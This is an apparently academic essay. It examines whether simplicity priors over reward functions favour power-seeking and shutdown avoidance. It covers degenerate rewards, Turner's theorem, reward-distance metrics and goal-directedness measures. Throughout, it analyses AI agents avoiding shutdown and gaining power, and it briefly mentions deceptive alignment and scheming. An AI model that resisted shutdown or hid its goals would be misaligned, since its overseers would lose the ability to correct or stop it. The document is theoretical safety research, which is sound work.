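- A shutdown reward outputs 1 for only one of the 128 inputs. The perceptron can do this only if exactly one digit of that input is a 1. There are seven such inputs, so the shutdown reward has a probability of 1/896 if the shutdown state has a label like 0000001, and zero otherwise.
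- If the label of the shutdown state is 0000000, the perceptron can't represent the shutdown reward, but it gives a probability of 1/128 to "0 in the shutdown state, otherwise 1". This is a reward for not being shut down, and it is exactly as likely as "always 0".

So relabelling the states can move weight from a reward for shutdown to a reward for avoiding it. The worked code has the same weakness when we shorten the name of X, but here the labels look like a harmless technical detail.

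Constants are far more likely in some other networks. If we add a random number to the perceptron's sum before checking its sign, and that number is usually much larger in size than the rest of the sum, it usually decides the output by itself, so the probability of each constant approaches 1/2. Mingard and colleagues find that the same happens as they add hidden layers of a common type called ReLU. In the limit, trivial rewards would have all the prior's weight. But constants have a probability of zero if the perceptron has no added number and each input is −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. Reversing the sign of every input then reverses the sign of the sum, so exactly half of the input combinations give an output of 1.

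The bias is very sensitive to the standard deviation of the random weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied it from 1 to 8 in networks with ten layers and seven binary inputs. At 1, the frequencies resemble those of the ReLU networks. At 8, the simplest functions are estimated to be about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, compared with about 1 per cent for the top function under the Zipf formula. The networks favour simple functions at both settings, but at 8 a constant function would be too rare to matter.

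According to the same study, even a strong preference for simplicity can leave simple functions with little total weight. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and the probability of each falls roughly as 2^−K, so each level of complexity has about the same total probability when the standard deviation is 1. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, states that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions. If 128 levels shared the probability equally, the ten simplest would together have about 8 per cent.

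The worked code concentrates its weight much more, giving three quarters of it to code words of four bits or fewer and the rest to the tables. Any simplicity prior over infinitely many reward functions must eventually concentrate its weight in a similar way, because it can't spread it equally over infinitely many levels. How quickly the weight declines depends on the language, which is one reason a preference for simple rewards is compatible with giving constants either 1 per cent of the weight or 28 per cent (18/64 in the worked code).

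All these figures describe networks before training. Mingard and colleagues present evidence that, among functions that fit the data, training mostly selects them in proportion to their initial probability, so the figures are relevant to what a network learns. But the experiments concern networks that classify inputs, so applying the results to goals assumes that an agent's reward function is the output of such a network, with inputs that describe the state. The perceptron shows how much the choice of inputs can matter.

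### Random programs in an intelligence test

Legg and Veness sampled programs that generate whole environments, including their rewards. They wanted to approximate a theoretical measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected total reward in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. They couldn't run every environment, so they generated random programs in an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions. At each step, the program receives the agent's recent actions and writes symbols to an output tape. The first symbol is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the agent's observation.

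Many random programs of this kind would be useless for testing intelligence. For example, any program that never reads the agent's actions gives a trivial reward. Legg and Veness discarded programs that lacked instructions for reading or writing, and those that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle.

A simplified calculation suggests that the first of these filters removes many programs. Suppose that the read instruction, the write instruction and the symbol that ends the program are equally likely at every position, and ignore the rule that brackets must match. The end symbol then appears after both instructions with probability 1/3, so only a third of programs contain both, and half never read the agent's actions. In this language, trivial rewards would therefore have at least half the weight before filtering, mostly because programs that ignore their input are easy to write.

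The filter does not remove every degenerate reward. Two of the shortest programs that pass it each have one read and one write instruction. The one that reads first can copy the agent's latest action to the reward, so the optimal policy is to always take the highest-numbered action. This is close to a fixed-action reward, although other actions may also earn something. The one that writes first gives the same reward at every step if its working memory starts blank. Legg and Veness remark that programs with fewer than five symbols don't produce very interesting environments, while many with thirty symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

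They do not report what share of the remaining environments is trivial, but their sampling method gives an indirect clue. In a sample of 200,000 programs that passed the filters, almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer. They then tested a learning agent with a sampler that makes scores more precise by concentrating on groups of programs where the agent's results vary more. The share of these short programs fell to 20 per cent.

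The sampler is designed to choose each group in proportion to its probability multiplied by the standard deviation of the agent's results. If we treat short and long programs as two groups, a fall in the share of short programs from 40 to 20 per cent implies that results varied only about three eighths as much among short programs as among long ones. Many trivial environments would have this effect, because Legg and Veness ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so a constant reward averages to exactly zero over the two runs. Environments that are easy to learn and give similar scores would have the same effect, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the short programs were trivial.

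## What these rewards do to the argument that simple goals favour power

The argument that simple goals favour power can be written as five premises:

1. The agent acts to maximise some reward function.
2. That function is probably simple, so a simplicity prior describes it reasonably well.
3. Most of the weight of a simplicity prior belongs to reward functions that favour gaining options.
4. The agent is competent enough to find the moves that its reward function favours.
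5. An agent that gains options in this way gains power that people should worry about.

Degenerate rewards are a problem for the premise about weight. They also put it in tension with the premise about simplicity, because a stronger preference for short descriptions shifts weight towards the shortest rewards, many of which are degenerate.

Shah and Turner have both tentatively given reasons to accept the premise about weight. Shah's reason was that he saw a link between simple utility functions and goal-directed behaviour. But an agent can be just as goal-directed without gaining options, for example if it climbs over every obstacle to reach an off switch.

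Turner went further, writing that under a simplicity prior "the power-seeking ones might have most of the measure". He reasoned that the rewards people write down usually add up over time, and that the agent can earn them repeatedly by the same means. Such an agent benefits from surviving because it can keep using whatever produces the reward. This holds for many ordinary goals, and even for a fixed-action reward that stops at shutdown. But a per-step shutdown reward also adds up over time, and the agent keeps earning it by staying shut down.

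In a discussion with Turner, one commenter proposed weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, which would probably involve a simplicity prior. Turner could think of one reward for states that gives no reason to seek power, the one that values dying most, and he expected others to be much harder to find. The commenter pointed out that every constant function is an example. Turner clarified that he meant there were few qualitatively different kinds. That may be true, but a simplicity prior assigns weight to programs, so two kinds of reward can have most of the weight if their programs are short enough.

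### Turner's theorem

Turner's 2021 theorem about simplicity priors replaces some of this intuition with a proof. Let P(H) be the prior weight of all reward functions under which H is strictly better than X, and let P(X) be the weight of those under which X is strictly better. The theorem is

P(H) ≥ 2^−c × P(X),

where c is the number of extra bits it takes to rearrange a reward function. It applies to any computable rewards for states in an environment with the kind of symmetry that the orbit theorem requires.

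For the four-ending example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Find a rearrangement that turns every reward function favouring X into one favouring H. Swapping the rewards of X and A does this, as in the orbit theorem.
2. Take any program for a reward function that favours X, and add some code in front of it. If the input is X, the new code changes it to A, and if the input is A, to X. The old program then runs on the result. If the new code takes c bits, the rearranged function has a description at most c bits longer than the original.
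3. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the rearranged function has at least 2^−c times the weight of the original.
4. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one. Adding up over all the functions that favour X therefore gives a total of at least 2^−c × P(X), and all of this weight belongs to functions that favour H.

For example, suppose "1 in X, otherwise 0" takes 10 bits and the swap takes 20. Then "1 in A, otherwise 0" takes at most 30 bits, so its weight is at least about a millionth of the shutdown reward's.

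Turner explains that the proof can't give the stronger result P(H) ≥ P(X) because some languages may make rewards that oppose gaining options especially short. The worked code with a separate code word for "1 in X" is one such language. There the swap lengthens a description by up to four bits, so the theorem guarantees H only about 1/64 of the total weight. H actually has 7/64, but X has 17/64.

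The proof also requires the rearrangement to work for every reward function that favours X, and randomness can prevent this. Suppose each move from H to an ending misses its target with probability 0.1, so that an agent heading for A lands in B instead, one heading for B lands in C, and one heading for C lands in A. If X gives 1, A gives 0.95, and B and C give 0, the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards of A and X makes A give 1 and X give 0.95, but heading for A is worth only 0.9, so the agent still shuts down. The swaps with B and C fail for similar rewards. One critic made this objection about a version of Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random, where no policy reaches any particular "game over" screen with certainty. The tendency to avoid shutdown may still exist in such a game, but this proof doesn't establish it.

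### Where degenerate rewards enter the proof

Turner notes in a footnote that constant rewards belong to neither side of the inequality, because they make everything optimal. Rearranging them leaves them unchanged, so it doesn't move them to either side. The theorem is therefore compatible with constant rewards having 1 per cent of the weight or 99 per cent.

We can include them by writing q for the share of the weight that belongs to indifferent reward functions, so that P(H) + P(X) + q = 1. Substituting this into the theorem gives

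P(H) ≥ (1 − q)/(2^c + 1).

If q is 1/2 and c is 20, the guaranteed share is about one in two million. Even if rearranging added no complexity, so that c was 0, the guaranteed share would be (1 − q)/2, which is at most half and shrinks towards 0 as indifferent rewards take up more of the prior.

Constant reward functions are easy to overlook. In one discussion of the theorem, a commenter sketched an argument that power-seeking goals are simpler than the goals designers intend. He assumed that the simplest function is at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest intended goal, and that rearranging it adds 15 bits. The simplest power-seeking function would then be at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest intended goal, and would have at least 32 times its weight. Another participant pointed out that the simplest function is probably a constant, in which case rearranging it leaves both moves optimal.

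The sketch works if it starts from the shortest reward that strictly favours X, which may well be the shutdown reward. But that reward must then be 20 bits shorter than the intended goal, and a constant that short isn't enough. The sketch also compares power-seeking goals only with intended ones, which may also favour gaining options. It doesn't show that power-seeking goals outweigh constants or shutdown rewards.

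The theorem covers fixed-action rewards only if each state records the agent's last action. In that case, under average reward, they belong with the constant rewards if actions still count after shutdown. If actions no longer count, the weight of these rewards adds directly to P(H), without any rearrangement.

By contrast, the proof starts from a shutdown reward, which favours X, and turns it into a reward that favours H. The theorem would guarantee nothing if P(X) were zero, but Turner considered this and thought it was impossible. It is impossible in the four-ending example, because "1 in X, otherwise 0" has a program. The more weight this reward has, the more weight the theorem guarantees to H, but the guaranteed weight is always smaller than the weight of the shutdown reward.

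### The length of the rearranging program

Turner originally claimed that c was a small constant that did not depend on the environment. His rearranging program searched through the permutations of the states until it found one that met the conditions of the power-seeking theorems, rather than storing a particular swap. This search needs only a short program, however many states there are.

But the program has to know the environment to test the conditions, and Turner had treated the environment as an input that didn't count towards complexity. He later corrected this. If inputs didn't count, a program that just copies its input could produce any string, so every string would be simple. The description of the environment has to count towards c, so the guarantee is weaker in more complex environments.

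A critic argued that even a very simple environment would need far more than 100 bits, including the code that checks the conditions. If c is 100, the theorem guarantees only that H has at least about 8 × 10^−31 times the weight of X. The critic added that H's true weight might be larger, but that the proof sketch did not show it.

The program can also produce a swap without searching, because it only has to carry out the swap, not check that it is suitable. In the four-ending example, it can name X and A without describing how the states are connected. In an environment with n states, naming two of them takes about 2 log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a thousand states, plus some code to exchange them. But c still depends on the environment, since a black-and-white screen of 100 × 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits to specify unless it has some pattern. Some symmetries also involve exchanging whole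 networks of states, which may take much more code than swapping two endings.

### Adding up many rearrangements

If many rearrangements of a reward function favour H, one could add up their weights, as Shah suggested in a discussion of Turner's work on histories. He wrote that for every reward function that does not favour power, there might be N others that do, each only slightly more complex. If N were large enough, their combined weight would exceed that of the original.

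The critic replied that a program also has to specify which of the N rearrangements to use. This takes about log₂ N bits, so if the original has a description length of K, each rearranged function has a guaranteed weight of 2^−(K + c + log₂ N). Adding up N of them gives

N × 2^−(K + c + log₂ N) = 2^−c × 2^−K.

N cancels out. The combined guarantee is 2^−c times the weight of the original, exactly as it was for a single rearrangement.

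The table below applies this to the shutdown reward, with c = 20. Suppose N endings lie beyond H, and we swap X with each of them in turn.

| Endings beyond H | Share of the orbit that favours H | Guaranteed weight of each rearranged reward, relative to the shutdown reward | Combined guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2^−20 | 2^−20 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 2^−30 | 2^−20 |
| 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 2^−40 | 2^−20 |

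As the number of endings grows, the share of the orbit that favours H approaches 1, but the guaranteed combined weight stays at about a millionth of the shutdown reward's weight. One very short shutdown reward can therefore outweigh all the rewards that this method constructs from it.

Shah accepted the objection and marked his original paragraph as wrong. He still thought similar results were likely to hold in practice, but that the case for them was weaker than he had believed and the effect was probably smaller.

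The same calculation limits one of Turner's replies. He argued that his bound is very loose, partly because it uses only one rearrangement when a great many would work, and he expected some of the others to be simple too. Using several can improve the bound. But if no description of a rearrangement is the beginning of another, the weights of all the descriptions add up to at most 1, so the method can never guarantee H more weight than X has, however many rearrangements we include.

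Turner also replied that if the bound were close to exact, the rearranged version of the prior would favour power with extremely high probability. The rearranged prior gives H at least the weight that the original gives X, so this is correct if few rewards are indifferent. But if half of the weight were on constant rewards, the rearranged prior could give H at most half. We would also still need a reason to believe that the rearranged prior describes agents better than the original.

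### Short programs of their own

A better reason to think the bound is loose is that a reward favouring H need not be a rearranged shutdown reward, a point Turner also makes. The proof describes "1 in A" as "1 in X" with X and A exchanged, but a program could name A directly. In the original worked code, both rewards take four bits.

More generally, suppose a language has a fixed template for "1 in this state, otherwise 0" and a separate name for each ending. If no name is the beginning of another, the names' weights add up to at most 1. If shutdown has the shortest name, at three bits, it is the simplest single goal and has a weight of 1/8. The other endings, however many there are, could together have a weight of up to 7/8, seven times as much. Shutdown would be certain to outweigh them only if its name had more than half of the available weight.

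This is the most promising route to the conclusion that simple rewards favour H over X. However, it assumes that the language doesn't strongly favour some states over others in how it names them, and shutdown may have a shorter description for reasons unrelated to names. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than plausible alternative goals, and count this as an advantage of their proposal. The alternatives that matter to a designer are useful goals, such as running a factory well. Shutdown may not be easier to define than every pointless goal, such as standing on one particular square, and a prior has to include those as well.

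In richer environments, some short programs favour gaining options without naming any state. For example, a program can read a number from the state, such as a score or an amount of money, and return it as the reward. How common such programs are depends on how the state represents the world. Returning the agent's bank balance takes a very short program if the balance is the first number in every state, but a much longer one if the state is a list of the positions of atoms.

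The treatment of shutdown can matter even more than any of these programs. Constant rewards are indifferent between the moves in Turner's models because those models continue to give reward in the terminal state. If rewards stop at shutdown, every constant except 0 favours one move or the other. A modelling choice that adds nothing to the length of the program can move some of the most heavily weighted rewards from one class to another.

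### Three different conclusions

People who say that simple goals favour power could mean any of three things:

| Conclusion | Condition | Does Turner's theorem establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that favour gaining options have some weight | P(H) > 0 | Yes, if P(X) > 0 |
| They have most of the total weight | P(H) > 1/2 | No |
| They have most of the weight among rewards that are not indifferent | P(H) > P(X) | No |

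A simplicity prior gives power-seeking reward functions some weight with or without the theorem, because "1 in A, otherwise 0" has a program. The theorem adds a minimum ratio between P(H) and P(X). Turner described the resulting probability as "non-negligible", which is hard to defend when the ratio could be 2^−100. He also concluded that power-seeking reward functions don't have to be too complex. That is a fair reading if c is small, because every reward that favours X has a counterpart favouring H that is at most c bits longer.

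The argument from simplicity depends on rewards favouring H having a majority of the total weight, and constant rewards alone can prevent this. If rewards favouring H had four times the weight of those favouring X, they would have a majority only if indifferent rewards had less than 37.5 per cent of the total. If indifferent rewards have half the total or more, a majority is impossible whatever the ratio. In the original worked code, the ratio is nearly four to one, but indifferent rewards have 62.5 per cent of the weight, so those favouring H fall well short of a majority.

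Restricting the claim to rewards that are not indifferent removes this obstacle. The theorem still does not prove the restricted claim, because it can guarantee at best that P(H) equals P(X), and only if rearranging carries no penalty. The restricted claim could be used to predict the choice of an agent already known to have a strict preference between H and X. Knowing only that the agent's goal is simple is not enough, because the goal might be a constant, so a prediction would also require knowing how an indifferent agent breaks ties.

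The claim that power-seeking goals are simple can be about individual goals or about the set of them. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, makes this distinction about the goals of such systems. People who call those goals simple may mean that the set is simple, not that any particular goal in it is simpler than some particular goal outside it. One way to measure a set's simplicity is by how much work it takes to narrow the whole space of goals down to that set.

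With four equally likely best endings, narrowing the space to goals that favour H takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.4, bits, while narrowing it to goals that favour X takes 2 bits. With 1,024 endings beyond H, the figures are about 0.001 and 10 bits. So the set of goals that favour H is very simple in this sense, even if every goal in it has a longer program than the shutdown reward. But the calculation assumes that all endings are equally likely to be best. If we calculated the bits from a simplicity prior instead, calling the set simple would only mean that the prior gives it a lot of weight, so its simplicity could not be a reason to believe that it has a lot of weight.

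### From preferring more options to seeking power

Even if most simple rewards did favour H over X, the argument would still have to connect this choice to behaviour that matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations facts about convergence don't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that these facts are more likely to help if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The choice between H and X is unusually favourable to the argument because one option leads to a single ending and the other to several.

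Thorstad questions the step from power in Turner's sense to danger. In that sense, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its own goals, so it is no surprise that agents would seek it. But we can't assume that achieving those goals would disempower humanity. Thorstad separates the claim that artificial agents are likely to pursue human disempowerment from the claim that agents already pursuing it will resist shutdown. Results about avoiding shutdown mainly support the second claim, which answers people who say we could just switch such agents off. Turner acknowledged at the time that getting from power-seeking to misaligned power-seeking "requires more work".

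Turner has since become much more critical of the essay in which he presented the theorem. In 2023 he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that a reward function used in training is not the trained agent's goal, and that real agents don't follow optimal policies. Since 2024 he has said that he no longer endorses the essay, though he still considers its technical explanations correct, because he thinks its speculation was wrong. For example, the essay suggested that symmetry arguments might help explain the prevalence of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system hides its real goals from its trainers. Turner now points out that deceptive alignment isn't known to be prevalent.

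These objections don't affect the inequality, because it holds for any function that an agent maximises. Turner has suggested that the power-seeking theorems are informative about utility functions that an agent uses internally to plan. In that case the prior has to describe the goals agents acquire, which may differ from the rewards their designers write. Turner now refers readers to later results, obtained with Tadepalli, that don't assume optimal policies. These results make the premise about competence less demanding, but they don't establish how much weight the simplest goals should get.

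## Excluding these rewards by definition

Someone defending the claim that simple goals favour power could exclude degenerate rewards by defining "goal" more narrowly, but this risks making the claim circular. If we define a goal as a reward function that favours keeping options open, the claim becomes true of every goal, and we learn nothing about agents from it.

Three questions help to distinguish a principled exclusion from an ad hoc one:

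- Can we state the rule without mentioning power or options?
- Does the rule have a use outside this debate?
- Does the rule apply equally to goals that favour power?

Some rules that sound neutral fail the test of equal treatment. Suppose someone excludes shutdown rewards because a goal should not single out the shutdown state. They must then also exclude "1 everywhere except X", which singles out the same state. In the worked code, this rule removes 5/64 of the total weight from rewards that favour X and 1/64 from rewards that favour H. If the reason is instead that a goal should not be about a single ending, "1 in A", "1 in B" and "1 in C" must also be excluded, and the weight favouring H falls from 19/64 to 3/64.

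A rule that passes all three tests may still be false for real agents, because the tests only check whether its defenders built the conclusion into it.

### Rewards that rank policies identically

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, and researchers use this principle to calculate how similar two reward functions are. They often learn a reward function from human data and want to know how close it is to the intended one. Comparing the values directly doesn't work, because reward functions with very different values can rank all policies identically.

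Watching a trained agent can also fail to reveal that it has learned the wrong preferences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

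Their method, called EPIC, first removes any shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A drawn at random. (Here, A stands for a random action, not an ending.) If R is a constant c, the result is c + γc − c − γc = 0. Shaping terms also become 0. EPIC then measures how strongly the two adjusted rewards correlate, which removes differences of scale.

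This second step fails for a constant reward. A correlation compares how two quantities vary, and a reward that is 0 everywhere doesn't vary, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) handles this case explicitly. Its metrics adjust each reward function and divide the result by its size, unless the size is 0, in which case the result stays at 0.

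One of their adjustments is easy to calculate for the four-ending example. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward that a fixed policy earns from state s. The adjusted reward for an action is the expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′). This measures how much better it is to take the action than to follow the fixed policy for that step. The table below uses γ = 0.9 and a fixed policy that chooses each action with probability 1/3. Each triple gives the adjusted rewards for actions 1, 2 and 3.

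| Reward function | At the start | At H | In X, A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 at the start and H, 9 in X, 10 in A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 for action 1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| 1 in X | 6, −3, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 in A | −1.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 6, −3, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reward in the second row is the trivial reward from the discussion of discounting, though it looks like a goal, and the adjustment reduces it to 0. The fixed-action reward, the shutdown reward and "1 in A" remain nonzero, and after division by size all three have size 1. If we use the same measure of size for distances, each is at distance 1 from the trivial rewards, and two rewards with exactly opposite preferences are at distance 2.

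EPIC and STARC treat some trivial rewards differently. EPIC ignores the environment's transition rule, because a move that is impossible during training may become possible later. It therefore counts "1 in Z" as a real goal even if no action leads to Z, and it doesn't reduce the fair gamble (1 for heads, −1 for tails) to 0. STARC uses the transition rule and assumes that we have removed unreachable states, so it reduces both rewards to 0. EPIC thus excludes agents that would gain nothing from any new ability, while STARC also excludes agents that have no use for the abilities in the model.

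The definitions of these methods don't involve power, and the methods are clearly useful outside this debate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still builds on EPIC and treats scaling, shifting and shaping as changes that preserve optimal policies. The special treatment of trivial rewards isn't an arbitrary feature of one method either. Skalse and Abate prove that any distance that bounds worst-case regret (the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function) from both above and below must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Any such distance must therefore give two trivial rewards a distance of 0 from each other and a positive distance from every other reward.

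The methods group all trivial rewards together but do not discard them. A simplicity prior over preferences instead of reward functions would do the same. It would add the weight of "always 0" to that of "always 1000", and complete indifference would remain in the prior with the combined weight. Excluding it requires the further premise that an agent that ranks nothing has no goal. This premise is reasonable, and it passes the test of equal treatment because a reward that strictly favours either H or X is never trivial.

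The rule is not enough to make the argument work. In the worked code under average reward, it raises H's share only from 30 to 41 per cent. It also fails to exclude constants with a little noise added, which count as full goals once they are divided by their size.

### Influence over reward

Another approach starts from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, the calculation has three steps:

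1. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Use each of these policies to predict the agent's decisions, and keep the one that predicts best.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

As a formula,

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[Σ (log q(d) − log(1/n))],

where q ranges over the policies from the first step, d is the action the agent takes, n is the number of actions available, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions.

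MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50, using natural logarithms. A coin toss averages −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, which equals one bit.

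The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over all decisions. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. If the agent's decisions cannot affect U, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy is then the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance, so the score is 0. This holds for every trivial reward, including the fair gamble.

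We can apply the score to the four-ending example by giving the agent two decisions and assuming that its actions still count in X. The table gives the score of an optimal agent in bits.

| Reward function | Optimal actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | anything, then anything | 0 |
| 1 everywhere except X | 2 or 3, then anything | 0.58 |
| 1 in X | 1, then anything | 1.58 |
| 1 in A | 2 or 3, then 1 | 2.17 |
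| 1 for taking action 1 | 1, then 1 | 3.17 |

The fixed-action reward gets the highest possible score, 2 log₂ 3, because only one course of action is optimal. With ten decisions, its score would rise to 15.8 bits, while the score for "1 in X" would stay at 1.58 because the agent's actions after shutting down don't affect that reward. If actions stopped counting in X, an agent rewarded for action 1 would have to take action 2 or 3 first, which would lower the fixed-action reward's ten-decision score by one bit.

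MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if we consider enough utility functions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over variables that leave out the agent's actions, such as the states of a Markov decision process. This is the restriction to states again, and it has the same weakness, because a state may record the agent's last action.

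They also mention penalising complicated utility functions, but a simplicity prior already does that, and it favours fixed-action rewards.

Excluding goals with a score of 0 removes trivial rewards and nothing else, and it passes all three tests. MacDermott and colleagues have a separate purpose, to measure a property that many concerns about AI depend on. They also prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. A pattern of behaviour therefore gets the same score whether being in X is rewarded or penalised.

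One could try to exclude more by requiring a score well above 0. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that this would count against goals that are easy to satisfy. Their agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares, next to a cliff, to reach a goal region. They found an optimal policy for each size of the region and measured its score with respect to the reward it was optimal for:

| Squares in the goal region | Score |
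|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 18.9 |

The score falls by about half as the region grows, although not at every step. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to more policies doing well, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

But a higher threshold would not reliably remove shutdown rewards before rewards that favour keeping options open. In the four-ending example, a threshold of one bit would keep "1 in X" and remove "1 everywhere except X", because two of the three actions at the start avoid X and only one leads there. The threshold removes rewards for goals that an agent could easily achieve by accident, and sometimes avoiding shutdown is such a goal.

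### Goals that take work to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed a measure that compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal behind it. A policy has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there is a goal U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g.

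K is description length, and D(ζ) measures how complex the beliefs are. So a high score requires a goal with a short description, simple beliefs, and no short policy that achieves the goal equally well.

The measure also addresses Shah's point that every behaviour is optimal for some reward function. When the reward function contains a copy of the policy, the two are about equally complex and g is close to 0. In a discussion of the proposal, someone suggested that such a reward is only slightly longer than the policy. Kosoy replied that even that is too long, because the goal has to be much shorter than the policy.

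However, if a program can work out the best policy from U and ζ, then g can be no larger than a small constant, because "the best policy for U in environment ζ" is itself a description of that policy and is only slightly longer than the descriptions of U and ζ together. Kosoy gives two ways around this. One is to use beliefs that no program can compute exactly, such as a simplicity prior over all computable environments. The other is to count computing time and memory as well as length, on a logarithmic scale, so that a search through 2⁴⁰ possibilities counts about as much as storing 40 bits.

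When computation is counted, a goal such as winning at chess can score highly. The rules and the goal are short to describe, but a policy that wins against good opponents has to store a lot of chess knowledge or do a lot of searching.

Degenerate rewards score about 0 if shutdown is one step away:

- Under a constant reward, any policy does as well as any other, including "always take action 1".
- Under a fixed-action reward whose actions still count in X, "always take action k" earns the maximum.
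- Under the reward "1 in X", "always take action 1" takes the agent straight to X.

In each case, a policy of a few bits is enough, which is no longer than the description of the goal and the environment. But the same is true of "1 everywhere except X", because "always take action 2" leads through H to B and stays there. The reward "1 in A" needs a policy that takes action 2 and then action 1, which is only slightly longer. So no reward for an ending in this example can score much above 0, whether it favours H or X.

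In other environments, the measure separates the degenerate rewards from each other. A constant reward always scores about 0, and so does a fixed-action reward if actions count after shutdown. If they don't, and the agent must outwit people who want to switch it off to stay on, "always take action k" no longer works and the reward can score highly. A shutdown reward can also score highly if the off switch is hard to reach. Goldstein and Robinson propose a button in a cryptographically locked safe, which would put this reward in the same class as winning at chess.

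The measure therefore passes the test of equal treatment, but only because it removes all easy goals, whether or not they favour power. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible has a goal that favours gaining resources, but if it has a button that prints money, it can achieve that goal by always pressing the button, so the measure excludes it. A defender of the argument from simplicity could restrict the argument to goals that take work, but would then need a separate reason to think that most of them favour options, since a hard goal may still end in shutdown, as the locked safe shows.

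Like description length, Kosoy's scores can shift by an additive constant when the language changes. This constant can be larger than every difference in the four-ending example. A threshold would have to be well above the constant, and a threshold that high removes every goal in a small environment.

### Success by chance

Kosoy has another formula that reweights goals instead of excluding them. It is part of a proposal for an AI system that infers what its user wants, and it gives a utility function U a weight proportional to

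2^−K(U) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent).

Simple goals get more weight, as before, and so do goals that the agent achieves better than chance would explain. Under a constant reward, every random policy does as well as the agent, so the denominator is 1 and the reward gets no extra weight.

Suppose a random policy chooses each of the three actions with probability 1/3 at every step. It reaches X with probability 1/3 and A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The next table starts with the weights of the shortest code words in the worked code and assumes that the agent attains the maximum of each row's reward. The new weights are not yet scaled to add up to 1.

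| Reward function | Original weight | Chance that a random policy attains the maximum | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 in X | 1/16 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 1 in A | 1/16 | 2/9 | 9/32 |
| 1 for action 1, over ten steps | 1/8 | 1/59,049 | about 7,381 |

The constant starts with four times the weight of "1 in A" and ends with slightly less. The factors of 3 and 9/2 match the MEG scores, since log₂ 3 is 1.58 and log₂(9/2) is 2.17.

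If we leave out fixed-action rewards and apply the formula to all the other code words, under average reward, the effect is substantial:

| Share of the weight | Indifferent | Favours H | Favours X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After reweighting | 23% | 64% | 13% |

However, this calculation matches each reward with a different agent, one that maximises that reward, while the formula is meant for one agent at a time. For an agent that goes to A, the reward "1 in A" has a weight of 9/32 and the constant reward has 8/32, so the two explanations are almost equally good. For an agent that goes to X, the constant reward still has the higher weight, 4/16 against 3/16. A random agent goes straight to X a third of the time, so doing this is weak evidence of a wish to shut down.

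The advantage of A over X also comes from the layout. A random policy needs two suitable choices to reach A but only one to reach X. If we swap X and B, so that shutdown lies beyond H, "1 in X" gets the factor of 9/2 and "1 in B" gets 3. The formula applies the same standard to both, but it gives a larger factor to endings that are harder to reach by chance, and shutdown is sometimes the hardest.

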